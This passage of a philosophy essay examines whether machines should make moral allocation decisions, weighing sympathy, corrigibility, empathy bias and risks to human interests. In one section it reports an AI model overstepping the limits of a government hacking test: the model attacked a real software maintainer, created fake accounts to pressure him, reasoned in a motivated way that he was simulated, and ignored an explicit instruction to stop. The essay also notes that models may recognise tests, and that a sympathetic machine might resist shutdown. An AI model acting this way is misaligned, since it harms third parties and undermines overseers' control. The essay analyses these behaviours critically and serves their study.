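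Formosa and Ryan would decide case by case whether to keep a human involved. They think a machine may need to make its own moral judgments if it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, if safety conflicts with something else that matters, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine, or if someone will be harmed unless it acts. This applies only where leaving the judgment to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. For example, a car about to crash can't wait for its passenger to decide. For weapons designed to kill people, they think we may well want to keep a human involved. Their examples of machines that should eventually make their own moral judgments include a robot triage nurse, which is similar to the hospital computer.

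The hospital seems to meet their conditions because its staff can't reach a doctor at night, but it could pay a second doctor to be on call. A car's passenger, by contrast, couldn't decide in half a second however much anyone spent. When someone says a human can't decide, they may only mean that it would be expensive to have one do so.

### If the computer were sympathetic

Now suppose the computer is sympathetic, so that A's good and B's good are both motives for it in their own right.

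Weizenbaum's argument would lose most of its force against a sympathetic computer. He thought that a computer's intelligence must be alien to human concerns, but this computer would share at least one of them, since it would want both patients to live. It would still be an outsider in other ways, because it would never have been ill or had a family. A visiting doctor from a very different culture would also be an outsider, but if she cared about her patients, we wouldn't call her alien to their concerns. Functional sympathy is enough for this reply, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who agrees with the Oxford essay that we know the weight of pain by having felt it. Felt sympathy would come closer, though a machine's pain might be so unlike ours that it taught the machine little about B's pain.

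Part of Sparrow's argument would weaken as well. A sympathetic computer that gave the bed to A would still be motivated by B's good, so if B died, it would have a reason to check whether its decision had been a mistake. That is much of what remorse does in a good doctor. Sparrow could reply that it isn't remorse, because nothing has happened to the computer that forgiveness could put right. Sympathy alone wouldn't give the computer a life history either. If forty hospitals ran copies of the same program, it would be hard to say which copy bore the guilt for B's death. Sparrow suspects that if a machine ever became capable of real remorse, we might no longer be sure it was a machine.

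It is hard to predict whether patients would be any happier with such a computer. Bigman and Gray tried to make HealthComp seem compassionate. One group of participants heard it say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, and another heard it say expressively that it did. The average permissibility ratings were 2.29 and 2.43, not a significant difference. But the second group rated its ability to feel at only 1.95 out of 5, so they mostly didn't believe it. The experiment measured how people react to a machine that claims to have feelings, which is very little evidence of how they would react to one whose sympathy they had reason to trust.

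Sympathy does almost nothing to solve the problem of responsibility. We don't excuse a doctor's negligence because she is kind, and a hospital that lets an untrained nurse allocate beds can't defend itself by saying that he cared. If the sympathetic computer passes over B for a bad reason that nobody could have foreseen, B still suffers an injustice that nobody is guilty of. Sympathy may even make this lack of a guilty person harder to notice. A computer that grieves for B, or appears to, will look more like something with its own intentions, and Bigman and colleagues expect people to blame machines that look like that. The people who should answer for the computer would then find it easier to keep quiet.

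The argument from self-government also applies to a sympathetic computer, because it doesn't depend on the computer being indifferent. A loving father who understands his adult daughter well may be a better judge of her suitors than she is, but he isn't entitled to choose her husband. Similarly, a town might find that a sympathetic computer allocates its beds more wisely than the town's own committee would, but the town would still be entitled to decide how to weigh need against benefit, and to change its mind. It might be less inclined to use this right, though, because it is harder to argue with an adviser who is kind and usually correct. For the same reason, people would be at greater risk of losing their moral skill.

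B's daughter might be glad to learn that the computer had searched all night for another bed. She could still ask who decided that a computer should choose between her parent and a stranger, and someone at the hospital would owe her an answer.

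## The objection that machines might act against human interests

B's daughter may also have a simpler complaint, which is that the computer acted against her parent's interests. Many people fear machine moral agents for this reason. Put as an argument, the fear looks like this:

1. A machine moral agent acts on its own judgment of what is right.
2. Its judgment may sometimes favour an action that goes against human interests.
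3. So if it has the power to act, it may act against human interests.
4. People shouldn't give power to anything that may act against human interests.
5. So people shouldn't give power to machine moral agents.

Whether the argument works depends on what "human interests" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

### Whose interests?

"Human interests" can mean the interests of one particular person. In this sense, the computer acts against human interests, because B needs the bed and A gets it. But a doctor who chose A would do the same, and giving the bed to B would go against A's interests. Leaving it empty would go against both their interests. Judges act against someone's interests whenever they send a person to prison. If people shouldn't give power to anything that may act against anyone's interests, they shouldn't give it to doctors or judges either.

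"Human interests" can also mean what people want. A doctor is right to go against her patient's wishes when she refuses to prescribe antibiotics for a cold. It can also be right to go against what most people want, since majorities have often wanted to keep some group from voting or owning property.

"Human interests" can also mean what is good for people, whether they want it or not. A machine that served human interests only in this sense would be alarming. Suppose a man has refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and then loses consciousness. A computer that ordered the transfusion anyway might save his life, but most doctors would say it had wronged him.

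Finally, "human interests" can mean humanity's survival and its control of its own future. Even these two can conflict, since a machine might protect people from war and disease by taking every important decision away from them.

If we have one person's interests in mind, a machine moral agent is almost certain to act against them sometimes, but it would be absurd to withhold power for that reason. If we have humanity's survival in mind, withholding power makes sense, but it is no longer obvious that the machine would threaten it. The argument seems stronger than it is when the meaning changes halfway through. A better version would be:

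1. A machine moral agent with enough power could do people grave and unjustified harm, or take away humanity's control of its future.
2. People can't yet be confident that it wouldn't.
3. People shouldn't give that much power to something unless they are confident that it won't misuse it, or can stop it in time.
4. So, for now, people shouldn't give machine moral agents that much power unless they can stop them in time.

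This conclusion concerns how much power a machine has and whether people can stop it, so it allows some machine moral agents and rules out others. A program that allocates one hospital bed can do grave harm to one patient a night, but the same program running every hospital in the country could do far more harm.

### Bad values, mistakes and unwelcome truths

A machine might harm people because it has bad values, because it has good values and makes a mistake, or because it judges correctly that human interests should give way.

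A machine can acquire bad values even if its programmers mean well. Suppose the hospital trained its computer by rewarding it whenever the unit's published survival rate went up. The computer would learn to prefer B, who has a 90% chance of surviving with the bed, and it might learn to turn away anyone who was very ill. Formosa and Ryan say engineers can give a machine values by programming a moral theory into it, training it on many examples of moral judgments, or combining the two. A programmed theory may have consequences that nobody noticed, and a machine trained on examples may learn the wrong lesson from them. Formosa and Ryan are right that people agree on many ethical questions, such as whether killing for fun is wrong, and that medicine has broadly accepted principles. This agreement helps engineers choose which values to aim for, but it doesn't show whether the machine has acquired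 them.

What a machine can do also matters. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, points out that designers give modern autonomous agents objectives and leave them to find ways to achieve them, so even the designers often can't predict what an agent will do. He thinks this is no real problem for an industrial robot or a chess program, because the actions available to it are so limited. A hospital computer that can only name a patient is similarly limited, but one that can send messages, order drugs and edit records has many more ways to pursue its objective, including some that its designers never thought of.

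A more familiar risk is that the computer may care about the right things and still choose wrongly, for example because a sensor gave it a false reading for A's blood oxygen. Doctors make such mistakes too, perhaps more often, but copies of a program can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose forty doctors each judge one case a night, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. They will make two mistakes a night on average. Forty copies of a program with a shared fault that appears on 5% of nights will also average two, but they will make none on most nights and forty on a bad one. A health service can probably cope with two patients in the wrong place, but it may not cope with forty.

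A stranger worry is that a machine with good values might act against human interests without making any mistake. Suppose a computer that manages experiments at a drug company halts a painful test on three hundred monkeys because the drug would only slightly improve hay fever treatment. Many people would approve, although the decision goes against the interests of people with hay fever. But the same reasoning may justify far more drastic decisions. The philosopher Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that equal suffering matters equally, regardless of species. People kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year. If Singer is right, a powerful machine that judged correctly might close most of the world's farms, whatever people wanted.

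### If the machine is right

Someone who trusts a machine's judgment in general, and sees nothing to fear in correct verdicts, can still reasonably doubt its verdict that human interests should give way. Suppose that human interests should give way in 1 of every 1,000 decisions the machine faces, and that it judges correctly whether they should 99% of the time. In 100,000 decisions, it will identify 99 of the 100 in which they should give way. It will also wrongly conclude that they should in 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 decisions. Its verdict that they should give way will therefore be right only 99 times out of 1,098, or about 9% of the time. The figures are invented, but if human interests should give way rarely enough, most of even a very reliable machine's verdicts of this kind will be false.

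If we somehow knew the machine was right, philosophers who think like Singer would say that human interests should give way, because belonging to the human species doesn't make anyone's suffering more important. Abolition went against slaveholders' interests, but that was no reason to keep slavery.

Bernard Williams disagreed in his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who come to know us well and conclude that things would go better without us. Williams thought we would then have to ask which side we were on. He believed that the universe has no point of view from which human beings matter or fail to matter. We value human life from within it, and he saw nothing irrational in defending it against the aliens' superior calculation.

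The obvious reply is that a racist could also appeal to loyalty to his own side. Williams's view is easier to accept when people are defending their lives than when they are defending what they like to eat. Most of us would excuse a man for fighting off an executioner, even if an impartial observer would prefer him dead, but not for beating his dog because he enjoys it.

One could also hold that the machine is correct about what people should do but has no right to make them do it. I may be certain, and even correct, that my neighbour ought to give more to charity, but I'm not entitled to take the money from his account. This is the best argument for letting humans prevail, though it is weaker when their choices harm someone else. If the neighbour is starving his children, an outsider may intervene. Farm animals have no vote in human decisions, so telling the machine to respect the outcome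 of a vote is not enough. It seems most defensible to let a machine in this position argue and refuse to take part, but not use force or deception. This would protect people from a machine that wrongly thinks it is right, but when the machine is right, those who would have benefited from its intervention would lose out.

### Safe machines or moral ones

Some philosophers think people can avoid most of these dangers by not giving machines moral judgment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, respond to machine ethicists who argued that robots capable of hurting people need ethics to prevent it. They point out that nobody has proposed giving ethics to other dangerous machines. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. If the aim is to prevent harm, they think engineers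 should build safe machines and limit where people use them.

They apply the same answer to machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, couldn't predict its next move. This worried nobody, because the program could only place stones on a board.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is among vulnerable people whom it could hurt. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Another of their examples is Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's speech and breathing suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on it, yet the operator makes every decision.

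Several machine ethicists replied in the collection by Poulsen and colleagues. Fabio Fossa argued that whether a machine has a moral role depends on the task. If a person needs moral agency to do a task, then handing the whole task to an autonomous machine hands over the moral role too. Adam Poulsen thought that a therapy dog would be better at its job if it really understood its patients' values. He gave the example of a care robot that keeps an elderly woman safe but doesn't notice that she is lonely. But he would allow machines only "limited moral freedom", which would let them make moral decisions in situations their designers had specified beforehand. He wouldn't give any to a surgical robot, because stopping to weigh values during an operation might injure the patient.

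Formosa and Ryan think that van Wynsberghe and Robbins are in effect recommending implicit ethical agents, such as the kettle with a circuit-breaker. Nobody disputes that machines should be safe, but a guard or sensor can't settle a conflict between one person's safety and another's, such as when A and B both need the last bed.

A weapons system designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, which Formosa and Ryan mention, shows both the appeal and the limit of the safety approach. Arkin constrained the system with the rules of war and added a component that can make these constraints stricter, but never looser, based on the results of the system's actions. This is a sensible precaution because a weapon that holds its fire too often is usually less dangerous than one that fires too readily. The hospital computer has no similarly safe way to refrain from acting. If experience made it more and more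 reluctant to allocate the bed, patients would die while the bed stayed empty.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that a machine's being dangerous is no reason to give it moral judgment, and most machines in a hospital don't need any. They could also say that the hospital should keep its computer out of the choice between A and B, as the emergency service keeps Corti out of the decision about whom to help. That is good advice wherever a person can do the job. Where no person can, someone has to settle the conflict in advance with a rule, or the machine has to settle it, and a rule written in advance will sometimes fit the case badly.

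### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026, an AI model attacked a person unconnected to the test it was taking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, was measuring the hacking ability of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking by Anthropic's generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people or organisations.

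In the worst case, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that the target may later install. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

While doing this, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it believed this, it may have had good values but been mistaken about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model carry on in a simulation without internet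 access, and separately asked it questions about the maintainer.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the model's reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes what it was supposed to prove. Every clearly bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack therefore acceptable. They think the model engaged in "motivated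 reasoning", probably because its training had favoured whatever conclusions let it complete its task.

This makes it hard to classify the attack as either a mistake or the result of bad values. If an accountant makes many errors, all in her own favour, we don't conclude she is just bad at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine that cared enough about strangers would have checked more carefully before deciding that this one didn't exist. The results also show why asking a machine about its values isn't enough. A hospital computer might explain well why it would be wrong to falsify A's records, and then falsify them in the middle of a long task.

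To find out how common this behaviour was, the researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Maker | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
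| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason, so a more capable model with the same values might have. Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their values, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had improved or had learned to recognise a test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might act differently if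 it thought they were real.

Anthropic studied similar incidents in its own tests and examined Mythos 5's training for the cause of the model's biased reasoning. It found no single cause, but found that such reasoning had become less common across its models over time.

None of this is evidence that Mythos 5 wanted to harm anyone or take control of anything. AISI had given it a task rather than a moral decision, and all the evidence comes from hacking exercises. Järviniemi and colleagues also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour. But in this incident a machine did act against a stranger's interests without justification, and it would be rash to assume that a machine running a hospital would always treat strangers better.

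### How far moral training carries over

If a model can give the right answer and do the wrong thing, its developers need training that affects its behaviour in situations they didn't train it for. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score, but not its results in separate audits.

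This is encouraging because it suggests a model can learn something more general than a list of approved answers. It also gives developers a reason not to train a model on the cases they will use to judge it. But a test of fictional dilemmas can't show how a model will behave during days of difficult work with real tools, and Mythos 5 was working on a long task when it acted against its own stated judgment.

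Some evidence also concerns catastrophic harm, which is closer to what people fear when they worry about humanity's survival. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severely bad values that showed up everywhere without anyone noticing. The company thought bad behaviour limited to certain situations was harder to rule out, but that other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe. One weakness it listed in its case was that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

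METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or moral training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

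The review was fairly brief, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions. The review suggests that people were relying on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that kind of safety will not last if the models keep improving. The review is not evidence that the models have bad values.

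### A machine with values that accepts correction

A developer that can't be sure what values its training has produced could try to build a machine that has no values of its own and simply obeys. Or it could build one that acts on its best moral judgment, and hope that the judgment is good. Anthropic has tried to combine the two approaches. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and why, is partly an attempt to explain how they fit together.

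Anthropic says there that it wants Claude to have good values and use judgment instead of following a long list of rules. One reason is that a model that cared only about obeying would have nothing to restrain it if it stopped obeying. For now, though, Anthropic asks Claude to give even higher priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Claude may disagree with Anthropic, argue its case, and refuse to help with something it thinks is seriously wrong, but it may not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, escape their control, or resist being shut down or retrained.

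A machine might accept correction simply because it knows it could be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). To see how it works, suppose the hospital computer proposes to give the bed to A. If this is right, the benefit is 10 points, and if it is wrong, the loss is 10. A doctor who vetoes the proposal brings the result to 0. The computer can act alone or let the doctor decide, and the doctor may be perfect or may judge wrongly 30% of the time. The expected results are:

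| How sure the computer is | Acting alone | With a perfect doctor | With a doctor who is wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 6.5 |

A computer that is 60% sure does better by consulting either doctor, but at 95% it does better by ignoring the fallible one. So this kind of humility disappears when a machine becomes confident, and a machine with bad values or biased reasoning may be very confident. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to accept oversight even when Claude is sure it knows better, and even if it is right. Anthropic admits that something will be lost if Claude's judgment is ever better than its overseers'. It accepts that loss because people can't yet verify an AI system's motives, and so can't tell whether a machine that resists them is right to.

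The main criticism of this combination is that its two parts conflict. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) explains that a machine that cares about a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing it, because the machine would then stop pursuing that goal. If Claude really cares about honesty, it has a reason to resist retraining that would make it less honest. Anthropic asks it to object and then allow the retraining. Critics can say that a machine that agrees to this either doesn't care much about honesty or may not keep the agreement.

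The first half of this criticism is too strong. A doctor who thinks her hospital's policy is wrong may protest and refuse to apply it, but not forge records, and nobody would say that she lacks values. She may think patients would be worse off if every doctor secretly overruled the others. But no hospital can retrain her until she agrees, so Anthropic is asking for something that people don't ask of each other. The second half is harder to answer by argument, because whether a model will keep to the arrangement under pressure depends on its training. The July attack continued in some runs despite an explicit instruction to stop, which is a reason for doubt.

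A different criticism is that a machine that accepts correction from its developer gives control to a company whose interests aren't the same as humanity's. Anthropic answers that it has this role because current law makes it responsible for the model, not because it is especially wise. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. That limits what the company could do with an obedient model, as long as it doesn't train the refusal away.

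Refusal is also less useful to a machine that decides alone. If Claude refuses to write a dishonest report, the person who asked for it can reconsider or write it without help. But if the hospital computer objects to the committee's rule for allocating the bed when nobody is available to respond, it still has to follow the rule, break it, or leave the bed empty.

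## Whether sympathy would protect human interests

How the computer handles a rule it objects to will depend partly on what it cares about. But sympathy alone may not make it safe for people to give a machine power.

### Harms that no rule foresaw

Suppose the computer has given the bed to A and finds another for B in a hospital thirty miles away. The only ambulance nearby is on its way to a man with chest pains, and the computer can redirect it. The committee's rules don't mention ambulances, because nobody on the committee expected the computer to deal with them. An indifferent computer whose only task was to find a place for every patient on its list would take the ambulance, since the man isn't on the list. A sympathetic computer would treat harm to the man as a reason not to take it. It might work out whether B or the man could wait longer, or check whether another ambulance was free.

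The best case for sympathy generalises from examples like this one:

1. People can't write rules that cover every way in which a capable machine might harm someone.
2. A machine that cares only about its task and its rules has no reason to avoid a harm that both leave out.
3. A sympathetic machine counts harm to people as a cost of its own, whether or not a rule mentions it.
4. So a sympathetic machine has a reason to avoid harms that nobody foresaw.

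Sympathy would also still motivate the machine if people lost the power to punish it or switch it off. Parents have almost total power over a newborn baby, and most use it to look after the baby. Sympathy can also make someone more careful about the facts. The AI model that attacked a stranger during a British government test in July had decided, on poor evidence, that the stranger was simulated. A model that cared about strangers would have had a reason to check.

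This is a good argument for preferring a sympathetic machine to an indifferent one with the same rules and powers. But it shows only that harm to a person would count against an action, and other considerations can outweigh that harm. The sympathetic computer might still take the ambulance for B, and the man might die because of a decision it made out of kindness. How well sympathy protects him depends on how much weight the computer gives him compared with everyone else it cares about, and human sympathy is a poor guide to that.

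### The child on the waiting list

In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) tested whether caring about one person can make people treat others unfairly. Batson uses "empathic concern" for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, so his subject is close to sympathy.

In one of the two experiments, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a child with a terminal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would make the rest of her life more comfortable. The researchers asked some participants to stay objective as they learned about her, and others to imagine how she felt. Other children were ahead of Sheri because they had waited longer or needed the treatment more. Participants could move her into the group that would get help immediately, but then children with a better claim would have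 to wait longer. Of the participants asked to stay objective, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those asked to imagine her feelings.

In the other experiment, participants assigned people to tasks, and those who felt empathy for one person were more likely to favour them. Afterwards, the participants who had shown favouritism agreed with the rest that it was less fair and less moral. So sympathy didn't change their idea of fairness, but it often led them to act against it. A sympathetic machine that knew the right principle might break it in the same way. Sympathy doesn't make favouritism inevitable, though, since about a quarter of the participants who imagined Sheri's feelings left the list unchanged.

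A little favouritism can change who gets the last bed. Suppose the bed would raise A's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and B's by 40. A is unconscious, while B is awake, frightened and charming. If the computer gives B's gain extra weight because it finds B more appealing, any multiplier above 1.25 will make B's gain count for more than A's.

| Weight on B | A's gain | B's weighted gain | Who gets the bed |
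|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | A |
| 1.25 | 50 | 50 | Neither has the advantage |
| 1.5 | 50 | 60 | B |

Any weight above 1.25 reverses the choice. Each time this happens, the expected number of survivors falls from 1.2 to 1.1, so about ten more people would die over a hundred such nights. No single decision would look suspicious, because a reasonable doctor could also have chosen B.

Differences of this size in how much people care are common. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), Batson described an experiment in which female students read about a volunteer helping someone called Kayla to recover from a badly broken leg. Kayla was a fellow student, a small child, a dog or a puppy, depending on the version. The students rated their concern for her on a scale from 1 to 7:

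| Who Kayla was | Average concern |
|---|---|
| A 20-year-old student | 4.25 |
| A 3-year-old child | 5.42 |
| A 5-year-old dog | 5.22 |
| A 4-month-old puppy | 4.84 |

The child's rating is about 1.28 times the student's, which shows that people's concern can vary a good deal between victims with the same injury. It doesn't show that the students would have given the child the last bed, because a rating isn't a weight in a decision. The students felt least for the person most like them, although Hume thought that resemblance to ourselves strengthens sympathy. Batson thinks sympathy for strangers grew out of parents' care for their young, which would explain why a helpless creature attracts more of it.

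A machine might also treat people unequally because it misjudges what they feel. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025) gave language models a persona with a particular race, nationality or religion and asked them to estimate how strongly someone felt an emotion in a described situation. The models gave higher estimates when that person belonged to the persona's group. The study tested prediction, not sympathy, and a hospital computer might never have a persona. But sympathy depends on estimating what others are going through. If a computer estimated B's distress at half its real level because B was foreign, it would do too little for B even if it weighted every patient's distress equally.

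### Bloom's spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks that results like Batson's are typical and that people would make better moral decisions with less empathy. In *Against Empathy* (2016), a talk at the Carnegie Council, he compared empathy to a spotlight. It makes us care more about whoever is in the beam, but we often point it at the wrong people, and it can't cover large numbers of people. When an American teenager, Natalee Holloway, disappeared in Aruba in 2005, the television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the crisis in Darfur, which killed at least tens of thousands of people.

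Bloom gives the example of a vaccine programme that kills one little girl but saves many other children. People can imagine her suffering and her family's, so they will probably demand an end to the programme. They can't empathise with the children it saved, because nobody knows which children would otherwise have died. A health service's computer that responded only to suffering it could observe would make the same mistake out of concern for children.

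Bloom's argument is narrower than his title suggests, because by "empathy" he means feeling what another person feels. He doesn't object to understanding people, and he favours compassion, which he describes as caring about people without sharing their pain. He says the best doctors care about their patients without feeling their pain, and that doctors who do feel it tend to burn out. A machine with functional sympathy could be like the best doctors, since it would want its patients to do well and might feel nothing at all. Bloom's argument might therefore not apply to it.

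The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2017) point out in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy* that compassion is biased in much the same way as empathy. People feel more compassion for those they know and those who are suffering now, and more for a single identifiable victim than for a crowd. They suspect that this is because compassion gets its motivating force from empathy.

The problem with numbers looks easier for a machine to solve than the problem of bias. People can imagine the feelings of only one or two others at a time, but a computer could estimate the feelings of each of ten thousand patients separately and add up the results. Bias is harder, because a machine that learned whom to care about from human writing and behaviour could learn our preference for the charming and the familiar along with our kindness.

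### Sympathy for one's own side

People can also lose sympathy for someone they regard as an opponent. Bloom described a brain-imaging study in which male football fans watched another man receive electric shocks. If they believed he supported their team, brain areas involved in their own pain became active. If they believed he supported a rival team, this response was weaker, and areas associated with pleasure became active. *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) reported two experiments in which empathy had more effect on people's willingness to help members of their own group than outsiders. The groups were cultural in one experiment and created by the researchers in the laboratory in the other, so the division needn't be old or bitter.

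People are sometimes willing to help their enemies. In a Red Cross survey in Afghanistan, 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering fighter who had killed someone close to them. Some of them may have been thinking of duty and felt no sympathy, and people may not do what they say they would. A large minority, 31%, said they wouldn't save the fighter, even though the fighter would be helpless.

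Sympathy for victims can lead to violence. Bloom and his colleagues told people about an imaginary atrocity in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists, and asked what the American government should do. People with more empathy favoured a more aggressive response. This is only a correlation, but it fits a familiar pattern in which leaders who want a war tell stories about the enemy's victims.

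In the case of the last bed, suppose A was driving drunk and hit B, who was walking home. Staff who feel for B may stop caring much about what happens to A. A computer that had learned sympathy from people might do the same, and it would then give A a weight far below 1 without anyone having decided that drunk drivers should die. Its concern for B would be enough to cause this, even without hatred of A, if it treated A as the cause of the harm.

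### Who else might count

Sympathy may cover too many beings, although the usual fear is that it will cover too few. The students who read about Kayla felt more sympathy for an injured dog than for an injured student. A machine that learned to sympathise with whatever can suffer, or appears to, would have no reason to sympathise only with humans. It might also care about hens or other machines.

Suppose a plan would cost each of 100 people 1 unit of welfare and give each of 10,000 other beings 0.05 units. The people might be farm workers who would lose some of their wages, and the others might be hens that would get slightly larger cages. If *w* is the weight that the machine gives to the other beings' welfare compared with people's, and it adds up gains and losses, it will go ahead if:

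10,000 × 0.05 × *w* > 100 × 1

If the machine gives equal weight to the welfare of hens and people, the gain is 500 and the loss is 100, so the plan goes ahead. The machine would reject the plan only if *w* were below 0.2. It could value a hen's welfare at a quarter of a person's, which many people would consider generous to the person, and still decide against the workers.

Setting a lower weight doesn't help for long, because the threshold depends on how many beings stand to gain.

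| Number of other beings | Their total gain at equal weight | The plan stops only if *w* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.002 |

However little weight each being is given, a large enough number of them will outweigh the 100 people, and there are billions of hens. If the beings are computer programs, anyone with enough hardware can make more of them, including the machine itself. So a machine that sympathised with other machines could tip any decision of this kind in their favour by making more of them, without caring any less about people.

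One could object that the machine shouldn't simply add up gains and losses. Each worker loses twenty times as much as any hen gains, so a machine that compared the beings one at a time and sided with whoever had the most to lose would reject the plan. People guided by sympathy might also reject it, because they are bad at feeling for ten thousand individuals at once. This limitation, which Bloom complains about, would protect the workers. A machine without it would need some other reason not to add, and sympathy doesn't provide one. Sympathy can motivate concern for each of the 10,100 beings, but it doesn't determine how to combine those concerns into a decision.

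Someone who thinks animals matter as much as people may welcome the machine's decision. But whether or not the decision is right, the workers could not rely on the machine's sympathy to protect their interests.

### Kindness against a person's wishes

Suppose a third patient, C, is dying of cancer. She has asked for a low dose of morphine because she wants to be awake when her daughter, who is flying in overnight, arrives. By three in the morning, C is in severe pain. The computer that controls her morphine pump cares about her, can see that she is suffering, and could end the suffering in a minute. It raises the dose, and C is unconscious when her daughter arrives at seven.

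People have a similar tendency. In three experiments, psychologists used cases in which it was impossible to both save someone's life and end their suffering. They found that empathy made participants give more priority to ending the suffering.

A defender of sympathy will say that the computer didn't understand what was good for C, which included seeing her daughter. This is partly right, and a computer that understood C better would have been slower to raise the dose. But the computer would still have decided how much the meeting was worth compared with four hours of severe pain. Even if it correctly concluded that C had made a mistake, she would have a complaint, because the decision was hers. The computer has to respect her choice even when it makes her life go worse, and sympathy alone doesn't ensure this because it is a response to how her life is going.

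Sympathy may also make a machine harder to correct. If technicians shut the computer down while it is searching for a bed for B, B may die. A computer that cares about B therefore has a reason to delay them, and the people watching might hesitate to overrule it because its reason is kind.

### Byrnes's two rewards

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to work out how the human brain produces kindness, hoping that engineers could build something similar into a machine. He has in mind a future AI that learns much as a human brain does, not today's language models, and he assumes that its programmers can choose what it finds rewarding.

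On his account, innate circuits in the brain signal reward or punishment, for example when we eat or get hurt, and we come to want whatever has led to reward. In 2024 he proposed that one of these circuits is central to our social motivation, and in 2025 he divided the rewards it produces into four kinds. The kind depends on whether we see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether we are responding to how they feel in general or to how they feel about us.

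| | How they feel in general | How they feel about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend, or someone I admire | Sympathy reward: I want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

Sympathy reward works much like the coupling in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing experiment, since it makes another's distress unpleasant for the agent. Byrnes thinks that just thinking about a friend's distress can trigger it, which is why bad news about someone far away can upset us. Approval reward can also arise when nobody else is present. We learn to imagine how people we admire would see us, and imagining their approval feels good. Byrnes traces pride and much of our habit of following norms to this reward.

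In notes published in 2026, he considered what would happen if engineers gave these drives to a very powerful machine. He would leave out the two hostile ones, perhaps by permanently setting the machine to "friend". He isn't certain this would work, because a machine with no capacity for spite might be worse at simulating the feelings of people who have it.

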